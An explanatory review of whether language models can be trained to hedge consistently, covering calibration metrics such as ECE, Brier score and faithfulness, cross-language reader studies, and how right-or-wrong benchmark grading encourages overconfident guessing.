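# Hedging in language models: whether it can be trained as a stable trait, and how it relates to calibration

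## Hedging, confidence and calibration

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "possibly", "I think" or "as far as I know", that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. Developers can train a language model to hedge more or less often. They usually want this training to generalize, so that a model trained to hedge on medical questions also hedges on tax law. They also want the hedges to be informative, so that a reader who double-checks only the hedged claims catches most of the mistakes. A model can meet the first goal and completely fail the second.

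### How training sets a model's wording

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this stage as learning the distribution of language, and they prove that it leads to false statements even when the training text contains none. Because the objective favours likely text, if people who write about drug doses tend to write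 "may", the base model will tend to do the same, whether or not the particular claim is uncertain.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with the kind of answer they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Developers who want a specialist model can also use continued pretraining, which applies the original next-word objective to raw text from one field, such as court judgments.

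All of these change weights that the model uses for every subject, so training on one subject probably affects answers about others. But the model may learn to hedge without learning to match its hedges to its confidence. Suppose a fine-tuning example answers a question with "I think it was 1961". The example makes that wording more likely after similar questions, but it might not tie the wording to the probability the model assigned to 1961.

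### Words, confidence and silence

The linguistic idea of a hedge goes back to George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, start from his account and from Bruce Fraser's later point that hedges let speakers adjust their commitment to a claim. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that, besides expressing doubt, people hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to limit the damage if they turn out to be wrong. A model trained on human text therefore learns from many hedges that had little to do with how likely the claim was.

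Confidence is the probability a model assigns to its answer being right. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it in several ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the largest. They can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears, or have the model report a number. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were the best calibrated of these estimates on multiple-choice questions, but were less well calibrated on free-form answers, where they partly measure how fluent the sentence is. Wang and Zhang (2026) warn in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a self-reported number may reflect a learned style of communication.

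Comparing a hedge with any of these means turning words into a number, which is a rough business: Ulmer and colleagues cite experiments in which people took "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, handle this by scoring a claim's decisiveness, the probability a reader would give to the claim judging only by the response. They estimate confidence by sampling 20 more answers and counting how many do not contradict the original. Faithfulness is then one minus the average gap between the two:

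$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \left|\,\text{decisiveness}_j - \text{confidence}_j\,\right|$$

where *n* is the number of claims in the response. Say 12 of the 20 samples are compatible with "1961", for a confidence of 0.6. A flat "It was 1961" has a decisiveness near 1 and scores about 0.6. If readers take "I think it was 1961" to mean about 60%, that wording scores 1. The measure penalises hedging on a claim the model gives consistently as well as a flat statement of one it does not (and the models tested in 2024 mostly did badly on it).

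That formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true, so a model that gives the same wrong date 20 times out of 20 without hedging is perfectly faithful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls such cases "honest mistakes". It argues that faithfulness is the more reachable goal because it depends only on what is inside the model, whereas a model can't supply a missing fact by inspecting itself. That seems right, but readers deciding what to believe also need the model's confidence to track its accuracy.

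A model can go further than hedging and abstain, which means declining to answer because its knowledge or evidence is insufficient. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions in six domains including law, to reward abstention. Their index subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the number of questions, so an abstention counts as zero. When they published it, a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. Such a model would make no errors but would give no help, whereas a hedged answer gives the reader something to check.

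### Two models with perfect calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives 70% turn out true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\right|$$

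Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that people prefer the weighted sum to a plain sum because the weighting stops a bin with three answers from counting as much as a bin with three hundred. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the squared error answer by answer. With $c_i$ for the stated confidence and $y_i$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

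$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

and again lower is better.

Two imaginary models each answer 100 questions. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70 right. Model B states 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% in the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both get 70 right in total, and both have an ECE of zero because each stated confidence equals the share of those answers that are right (for Model B, 54 out of 60 is 90% and 16 out of 40 is 40%).

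A's Brier score is 0.21, the average of 0.3² = 0.09 for each right answer and 0.7² = 0.49 for each wrong one. B's is lower, at 0.15. Its 90% group contributes 54 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.4 and its 40% group contributes 16 × 0.36 + 24 × 0.16 = 9.6, for a total of 15 over 100 questions.

B's stated confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, a property called discrimination that A lacks. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip, and its reader can only keep all the answers or discard them all. B scores about 0.79. Discarding the answers B gave with 40% confidence cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%, but also loses 16 correct answers.

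So ECE can reward a model for telling the reader nothing. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes an "absurd" procedure that replaces the top probability on every item with the model's average accuracy and gets a perfect score for it. The Brier score resists this better because it is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probability gets the best expected score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states *c*, the expected penalty is

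$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. This also makes the score attractive as a training reward. A model that gives 70% to answers with a 90% chance and answers with a 40% chance alike pays for it on both.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in small open models answering factual and mathematical questions. The models rated their confidence with one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted into probabilities. On the 842 questions for which every confidence signal was available, these ratings had an ECE of 0.037, much better than the 0.070 for agreement among repeated samples. But their Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147), and their resolution (how far accuracy in each confidence group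 departs from overall accuracy) was half as large. Most of the ratings were close to the average accuracy of 28%, much like Model A's. This result is relevant to hedging because the models expressed their confidence in words rather than numbers.

Adding "probably" to every sentence lowers a model's expressed confidence uniformly, which doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that correction methods that shrink confidence across all questions lowered ECE without improving this distinction. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, recalibration lowered ECE in each language but didn't change the share of questions a model could answer at its English error rate.

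Good discrimination is also hard to achieve. Yona and colleagues (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which is typical for factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

### When the subject changes

So far A is uninformative but calibrated. On other subjects it can lose its calibration too. If it still attaches "70%" to every answer, it is 25 points underconfident in an easy subject where it is right 95% of the time, and 25 points overconfident in a hard one where it is right 45% of the time.

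| Model A, always "70%" | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original subject | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Easy subject | 95% | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Hard subject | 45% | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Easy and hard pooled equally | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |

The bottom row pools the two subjects, and their errors cancel. A therefore appears perfectly calibrated on the mixed test set, although it is badly off on every question in it. The Brier column can also mislead. A's score improves in the easy subject because easy questions incur smaller penalties, even as its calibration gets much worse.

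Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for this sort of cancellation in 12 base models on four benchmarks, without specifying the groups in advance. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and benchmark, the error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and in those cases the region held 41% of the test questions on average. A stricter standard, multicalibration, requires calibration within every group on a list, so that a score means the same thing on medical questions as on the rest, but it doesn't protect groups left off the list. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this standard to language models.

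Swings in accuracy of this size are common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that 26.6% of the references in model-written academic text on language processing and AI were invented, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering. A fixed caveat that matched the error rate for the AI references would understate the engineering rate by more than 23 percentage points. Stated confidence often fails to change with accuracy, even after training that targets it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward built on the Brier score and then compared its results on two mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

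Uniform hedging, which occurs at much the same rate whatever the model's confidence, cannot stay calibrated where accuracy varies. Conditional hedging rises as confidence falls, and Model B can illustrate it. Suppose "40%" counts as B's hedge and B answers 100 questions in the hard subject. If it attaches "40%" to 90 answers and "90%" to only 10, and each label keeps its old accuracy, it gets 36 + 9 = 45 right and is still perfectly calibrated. Its hedging rate has risen from 40 in 100 to 90 in 100. Someone who only counted hedges would conclude that the trait was unstable, even though the rule that links hedges to confidence, which is what is worth keeping, had not changed.

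### What "stable" has to mean

Researchers loosely call a pattern of behaviour in a model a trait when it shows up across many subjects and situations. Asking whether hedging is a stable trait combines three questions that need different tests.

Training the model on one set of topics and counting hedges on another tests whether the behaviour appears in new subjects. Repeating the count after a user has pushed back, or after another round of fine-tuning on something unrelated, tests whether it lasts. Counting hedges can't show whether they still follow the model's confidence in the new subjects. That requires a confidence estimate for each answer, and also an answer key if the aim is calibration and not just faithfulness, because B's hedges could still track its confidence perfectly in a subject where its "40%" answers are right only 20% of the time. The reader would still know which answers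 to doubt, but not how much to doubt them.

Model A fully passes the first two tests but completely fails the third. A model can also fail less obviously. Yona and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that it may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare. On a quiz about obscure towns, this would look like real conditional hedging, because the model tends to get the questions with rare names wrong. On a page of arithmetic, the same model would stop hedging even though it might still make mistakes.

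## Whether hedging words match confidence, and what readers take from them

A hedge is useful only if the model's wording matches its confidence and readers can tell from that wording how much to trust the claim. Either condition can fail without the other. For example, a model could write "probably" exactly when it should, but readers might skip over the word.

### Scoring a model's wording

Scoring faithfulness requires measuring how decisively each claim is worded and how confident the model is in it. Yona and colleagues, who introduced the score in a 2024 paper, used a second language model as a judge for both. The judge rated decisiveness from the wording and confidence by looking for contradictions among the resampled answers. To test the decisiveness ratings, the researchers inserted hedges such as "highly likely" into 100 answers and found that the ratings generally agreed with survey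 data on how people read those phrases. For another 100 examples, the judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

A language model can judge how sure a sentence sounds. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o's ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with people's. But the assertiveness of model-written explanations was only weakly related to the model's internal certainty. The difficulty seems to lie in choosing wording that matches that certainty.

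Averaging faithfulness over all of a model's answers gives a misleading comparison. If a model never hedges, its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness is just its average confidence. On easy questions that might be 0.9, even though the model has expressed no doubt about anything. The usual remedy is conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG, which gives every level of confidence the same weight. Researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the bins:

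$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\;\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i \in B_b} F_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the faithfulness of answer *i* and $B_b$ is the set of answers in bin *b*. A model that never hedges scores close to 0 in the lowest bin and close to 1 in the highest, so its average across the bins is 0.5.

Yona and colleagues used 0.5 as their baseline, and in 2024 the models barely beat it. Given an ordinary prompt, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, because they didn't hedge at all. Telling them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, but most models gained little. They hedged some claims that they gave consistently and stated some shaky ones flatly. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports much the same for later models: scores near or below 0.5 without special instructions, and gains of up to 0.2 with them, though the best instruction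 differed from model to model. By May 2026, according to Yona and colleagues, the best models typically scored between 0.5 and 0.7. (Developers can also train for faithfulness directly, as in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).)

Even these scores may flatter the models. The 0.5 baseline is right for a model that never hedges, but it is too low for a model that hedges everything. Suppose every answer has the same decisiveness *d*, whatever the model's confidence *v*. With narrow enough bins, the score is

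$$\text{cMFG} = 1 - \int_0^1 |d - v|\,dv = 1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

Setting *d* to 1 gives 0.5, as expected. Setting it to 0.7, for a model that puts "probably" on every sentence, gives 0.71, and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.75. Uniform hedging would therefore have scored higher than every model in the 2024 study and at or above the top of the 2026 range, even though it gives readers no information about which claims to doubt. When a prompt or training method raises cMFG, the model may just be hedging more. To find out, researchers can check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence across answers. That correlation was weak in both the 2024 study and *MetaFaith*.

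The measure can also score faithful models too low. Some models are never less than 60% confident, so their six lowest bins are empty. If researchers give the empty bins a score of 0.5, a model that is perfectly faithful everywhere else scores only 0.7. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) proposes a revised version, cMFG*, that averages only over the range of confidence a model uses. This is fairer to models with a narrow range, but it scores uniform hedging even higher. Across a range from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 is off by only 0.1 on average, so it scores about 0.9.

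### Which confidence?

All of this assumes that the confidence estimate is sound, which is harder to defend for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the steps one at a time. They kept the reasoning up to a given step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many agreed with what the model had originally written next. They also estimated confidence in two other ways, one using token probabilities and one that added the model's internal activations.

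The three estimates often disagreed about the same text. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, got 11% of its answers right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Its average confidence was 0.61 judging by token probabilities, 0.70 by resampling and 0.82 by the method that used activations. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55. By any of the three estimates the model sounded less sure than it was, yet it still sounded far surer than an accuracy of 11% would justify. (The comparison is loose, because the confidence and decisiveness figures are averages over reasoning steps while accuracy refers to final answers.)

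Gani and colleagues tested seven models on five datasets, including one of legal reasoning. Reasoning training did not by itself make the models' wording more faithful to their confidence. The evidence is from two pairs of small models, with and without the training, so this may not hold for the largest ones. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly did not help the reasoning models.

### Whether a marker has a meaning of its own

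Decisiveness scores are based on how people read a model's words, which may be unfair. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% confident, people would misread it, but they could learn what the word meant for that model. Inconsistent use is a worse problem. If "perhaps" went with 80% confidence in one place and 40% in another, readers couldn't learn a single meaning for it. Researchers study both possibilities using epistemic markers, which include hedges and strengtheners such as "definitely".

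Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, used human ratings to convert confidence markers into numbers. They started with values for 115 markers from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such markers, then used the human values to score how confident each answer sounded. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that answers that sounded surer to people were more likely to be wrong.

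The researchers then fitted new values to each model's answers, adjusting the number attached to each marker until the numbers best predicted which answers were right. On other questions, the new dictionary raised GPT-4o's AUROC in mathematics to about 0.6. Some of the values fitted to its answers on a set of science questions are a long way from the human ones:

| Marker | Value people give it | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
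|---|---|---|
| "almost certain" | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| "very likely" | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| "likely" | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| "I think" | 0.63 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o probably wasn't wrong every time it wrote "likely", so the zero may come from a shortage of examples. Answers beginning "I think" were right more often than those marked "very likely", the reverse of what an ordinary reader would assume. However, these numbers come from one older model and one dataset, and they measure whether the model's answers were right, not how confident it was.

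Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured confidence itself in 13 models across 11 datasets. They told the models to answer briefly and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. For each marker, they used resampling to estimate the model's confidence in every sentence containing it, then averaged the estimates. They call this average the marker internal confidence, and they also calculated it for sentences with no marker.

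Within a dataset, the averages were fairly dependable. A marker's average on one set of questions predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that marker to within 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When the researchers applied the averages to a different dataset, the typical error grew to between 0.12 and 0.29.

The confidence levels behind "possibly" and "almost certainly" were mostly not far apart, which makes an error of 0.2 harder to tolerate. The table below gives the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for the same marker's confidence across datasets and for different markers' confidence within a single dataset. The last two columns show how well the ranking of markers in one dataset matched the ranking in another, where 1 is a perfect match.

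| Model (Liu and Cohan) | Same marker, different datasets | Different markers, same dataset | Rank match | Rank match without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

In 12 of the 13 models, the spread between datasets was larger than the spread between markers, so changing the questions usually altered a word's meaning more than choosing a different word did. A model that used markers at random would produce a similar pattern, because every marker would take on the average confidence of the dataset. The markers would then look alike within a dataset and shift together between datasets.

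The models weren't quite that bad, since most of them ranked the markers in a similar order from one dataset to the next. But much of the agreement came from a single distinction. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the match fell sharply in four of the five models in the table. For practical purposes, then, many of these models have a vocabulary of about two words, hedged and unhedged. (The researchers are slightly more generous. They see signs of several distinct levels of confidence in the larger models, squeezed into a narrow range.)

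Newer models' markers can look more stable without being more informative. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the spread of a marker's confidence between datasets was only 0.11, among the lowest in the study. The spread between its markers was even lower, at 0.08. A marker can easily keep the same meaning across datasets when all the markers mean nearly the same thing.

Difficulty seems to explain part of the shift between datasets. In eight of the 13 models, the confidence attached to a marker correlated at 0.6 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset, so "probably" tended to go with higher confidence on easy questions than on hard ones. Readers should therefore discount the same word more in a hard subject, but to do that they need to know which subjects the model is less accurate in. The datasets also differ in format, so these results can't show how much of the shift is due to subject matter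 alone. Some words also change meaning between fields, as "may" does when a contract uses it to grant permission.

The researchers also tried a prompt telling the model that it has good access to its own uncertainty, a technique known to improve faithfulness as people would judge it. The spread between markers shrank in all four models they tested (from 0.29 to 0.13 in Llama-3.1-8B). A prompt can make a model sound suitably cautious while making its hedges less distinct from one another, a concern that also follows from how cMFG is calculated.

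Both problems are real, but the lack of a steady meaning is more serious. A dictionary can correct for a model that uses "very likely" in an odd but consistent way. Duan and colleagues found that a dictionary fitted to one model's answers to science questions also worked fairly well on other models' answers to the same kind of question. But Liu and Cohan's evidence suggests that a dictionary would need revising for each new subject.

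### Hedges in different languages

Readers also differ in how they interpret hedges. Terranova and colleagues collected 560 hedged answers, 80 in each of seven languages, and asked native speakers for the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give each answer. The average gap between the two ranged from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than most others did, and Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values. These figures are rough because each phrase had only seven to ten raters.

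For about 11% of the phrases, the ranges given by raters who spoke the same language fell into separate groups that didn't overlap. Often one unusual rater caused the split, but Japanese had several real splits. For a Japanese double hedge meaning roughly "I can't say for sure, but it may be A", some raters put the chance near zero and others thought the doubt was only moderate.

Models also follow the hedging habits of each language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages, with examples of both certain and uncertain wording. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's confidence markers were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. This matches what linguists have found about human speakers. GPT-4o's accuracy was almost the same in the two languages,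 at 77% and 76%, so the difference in hedging reflected custom and would have misled anyone who took it as a sign of reliability. When GPT-4o used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin.

### What readers do

In the same study, Rathi and colleagues measured how people react to these phrases. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese, and also tested everyone in English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences in personality or general trust in AI can't easily explain the results.

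People relied less on hedged answers than on confident ones, so hedges do have some effect. They still relied on strong wording about two thirds of the time. The researchers multiplied this rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, to estimate how often a reader would accept a confident mistake:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader relies on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
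| GPT-4o is wrong when strongly worded | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Both | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese has the highest risk, although GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on an answer with any kind of marker, including a hedge, when reading Japanese than when reading English. The bottom row covers only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o gave less often in Japanese, so it doesn't show that Japanese readers would accept more mistakes overall.

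People relied even more on answers with no marker than on those with strong wording. They seem to take the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. That would be reasonable if the model hedged whenever it was unsure, but the studies of faithfulness found that many models rarely hedge unless asked.

A much larger experiment suggests that readers react only slightly to stated confidence. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were right and some were wrong. Some screenshots indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence, such as a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. Others added only source icons, or nothing.

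On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, participants gave high-confidence answers an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. The difference was tiny even though, among participants shown a percentage, one group saw 85% and the other saw 30%. Participants at first trusted answers with labels and source icons slightly more than answers with percentages. That difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right, and trust then depended almost entirely on correctness.

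When participants found out that an answer was wrong, they lost more trust in the chatbot if it had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious indicators. But each person saw only one answer, so they couldn't learn whether the indicator was reliable, and the study measured opinions of the chatbot rather than decisions to act on its advice. People who used a reliable indicator every day might well pay more attention to it.

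### When an answer is available

Hedging is supposed to keep readers aware of what they don't know, but merely having an AI's answer available may work against that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would not be a sensible shortcut.

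In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a replication with prewritten AI answers, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, the rate fell from 35% to 1%. Across the experiments that included groups with no money at stake, people with AI advice got 9% of the questions right, compared with 27% for those without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

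Financial incentives made participants with AI a little more willing to decline to answer. They declined 8% of the time, up from 2%, when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, with a reminder at every question. Participants without AI declined 41% of the time. People also asked for advice less often when money was at stake, and got more answers right.

None of the experiments varied how the AI worded its advice, so they can't show whether "I think it's green" would have left more people willing to say "I don't know" than "It's green". Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. If so, a hedged answer might do almost as much harm as an unhedged one, and only an abstention would leave the reader's doubt intact. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test. The AI in these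 experiments was also almost always wrong. If it had usually been right, people could reasonably have stopped saying "I don't know".

### Words, numbers or no answer

Numbers are less vague than hedges, but at the moment they can be worse calibrated. Terranova and colleagues compared four ways of getting confidence from 23 models of up to 32 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, and stated percentages were the worst calibrated. The models favoured multiples of five, and on questions with four options they sometimes gave their chosen answer less than 25%, the chance that a blind guess would be right. Hedges, converted into probabilities using the native speakers' ratings, were better calibrated.

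Asking models for a hedge may also make their token probabilities less well calibrated. The ECE of those probabilities was 0.11 when the models only picked an option, but 0.28 when they had to phrase their confidence in the same answer. Where software can read the token probabilities, it may be better to take them from a plain answer and add the hedge afterwards.

Readers also find percentages ambiguous. Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them to labels, but they disagreed about what a figure like 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One assumed high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A percentage probably needs a short explanation beside it, and it would be most useful to people who have a definite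 threshold for acting.

Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues as evidence that hedges can reduce overreliance, although Warren and colleagues note that the effects depended heavily on phrasing. Most models use different hedges almost interchangeably, so a developer would probably lose little by limiting a model to one or two standard hedges, each tied to a fixed level of confidence. Readers would have fewer phrases to learn, and researchers could spot failures more easily by checking each phrase against accuracy in each subject.

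Abstention is the clearest of the three signals and gives the reader no wrong answer to accept. It also withholds right answers, so it makes most sense when a mistake would be serious and the reader can look elsewhere.

Too much hedging also has drawbacks, but researchers have studied them far less than overconfidence. The most direct evidence is an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues summarise. Highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but also more likely to reject right ones. Warren and colleagues argue for cautious indicators despite this, reasoning that people see following wrong advice as worse than ignoring right advice.

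Models may also hedge in ways that convey no specific doubt. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays written by models with 150 written by humans. The models' essays had twice the density of "performed hesitancy", which means remarking that a question is complex without giving grounds for doubt. However, the prompts had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which could explain some of the difference.

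Readers who constantly see hedging phrases might stop noticing them. No experiment covered here followed people for long enough to find out, but the Japanese results from Rathi and colleagues hint at this. Weak wording is normal in Japanese, and the same bilingual readers were more inclined to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English.

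## How ordinary training makes models hedge or sound sure

A model's hedging is often a side effect of training aimed at something else, such as getting more answers right or writing answers that people prefer. Developers may never have decided how often the model should say "probably". This may partly explain why so many models rarely hedge unless asked, and why their hedges match their confidence only loosely.

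### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - c(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. If the penalty is three points, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

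The imaginary Model B can illustrate how much this matters. It got 54 of its 60 "90%" answers right and 16 of its 40 "40%" answers right.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Worth answering above | B's score if it answers everything | B's score if it skips its 40% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 36 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, model B loses 16 points by skipping the questions on which it has low confidence. When they do carry a penalty, skipping those questions raises its score. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, so it has no less certain group to skip. If a mistake loses three points, its best strategy is to answer nothing.

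Most tests don't penalize wrong answers. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. AA-Omniscience, an exception, deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a model should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

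Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more specialised tests of this kind won't be enough. They say a single test can discourage a model from starting every answer with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests. But a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every major benchmark. They propose changing the existing benchmarks instead, so that each question includes the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence a model needs before answering. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people already include a stated penalty, such as India's JEE entrance exam for engineering colleges.

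Stating the threshold also improves the test. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one may depend on the scoring rule. If the question states the threshold, researchers can ask the same model the same questions at 50%, 75% and 90%, and check whether it abstains more as the penalty for mistakes rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. It is useful because it doesn't require the model to report a number, which many models do poorly.

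The argument about scores is clearly correct, but how much it explains about training is less certain, because a benchmark can't change a model's weights by itself. Right-or-wrong grading affects the model when developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions, or when they use the same grading as a reward in reinforcement learning. Data that OpenAI published in 2023 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities from GPT-4's base model matched its accuracy well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. That training rewarded other things too, so the comparison can't show that right-or-wrong grading was responsible.

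### Why a calibrated base model can still sound too sure

Kalai and colleagues also explain why base models tend to start out calibrated. If a base model puts too much of its total probability on the texts it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities down would lower its training loss, the penalty that pretraining minimises, so pretraining tends to remove the mismatch. This kind of calibration is weaker than a low ECE because it only compares totals on either side of one cut-off. It also concerns the model's internal probabilities, not the wording of its answers.

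Even a base model with this property makes things up. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, and one mention isn't enough for the model to learn it reliably.

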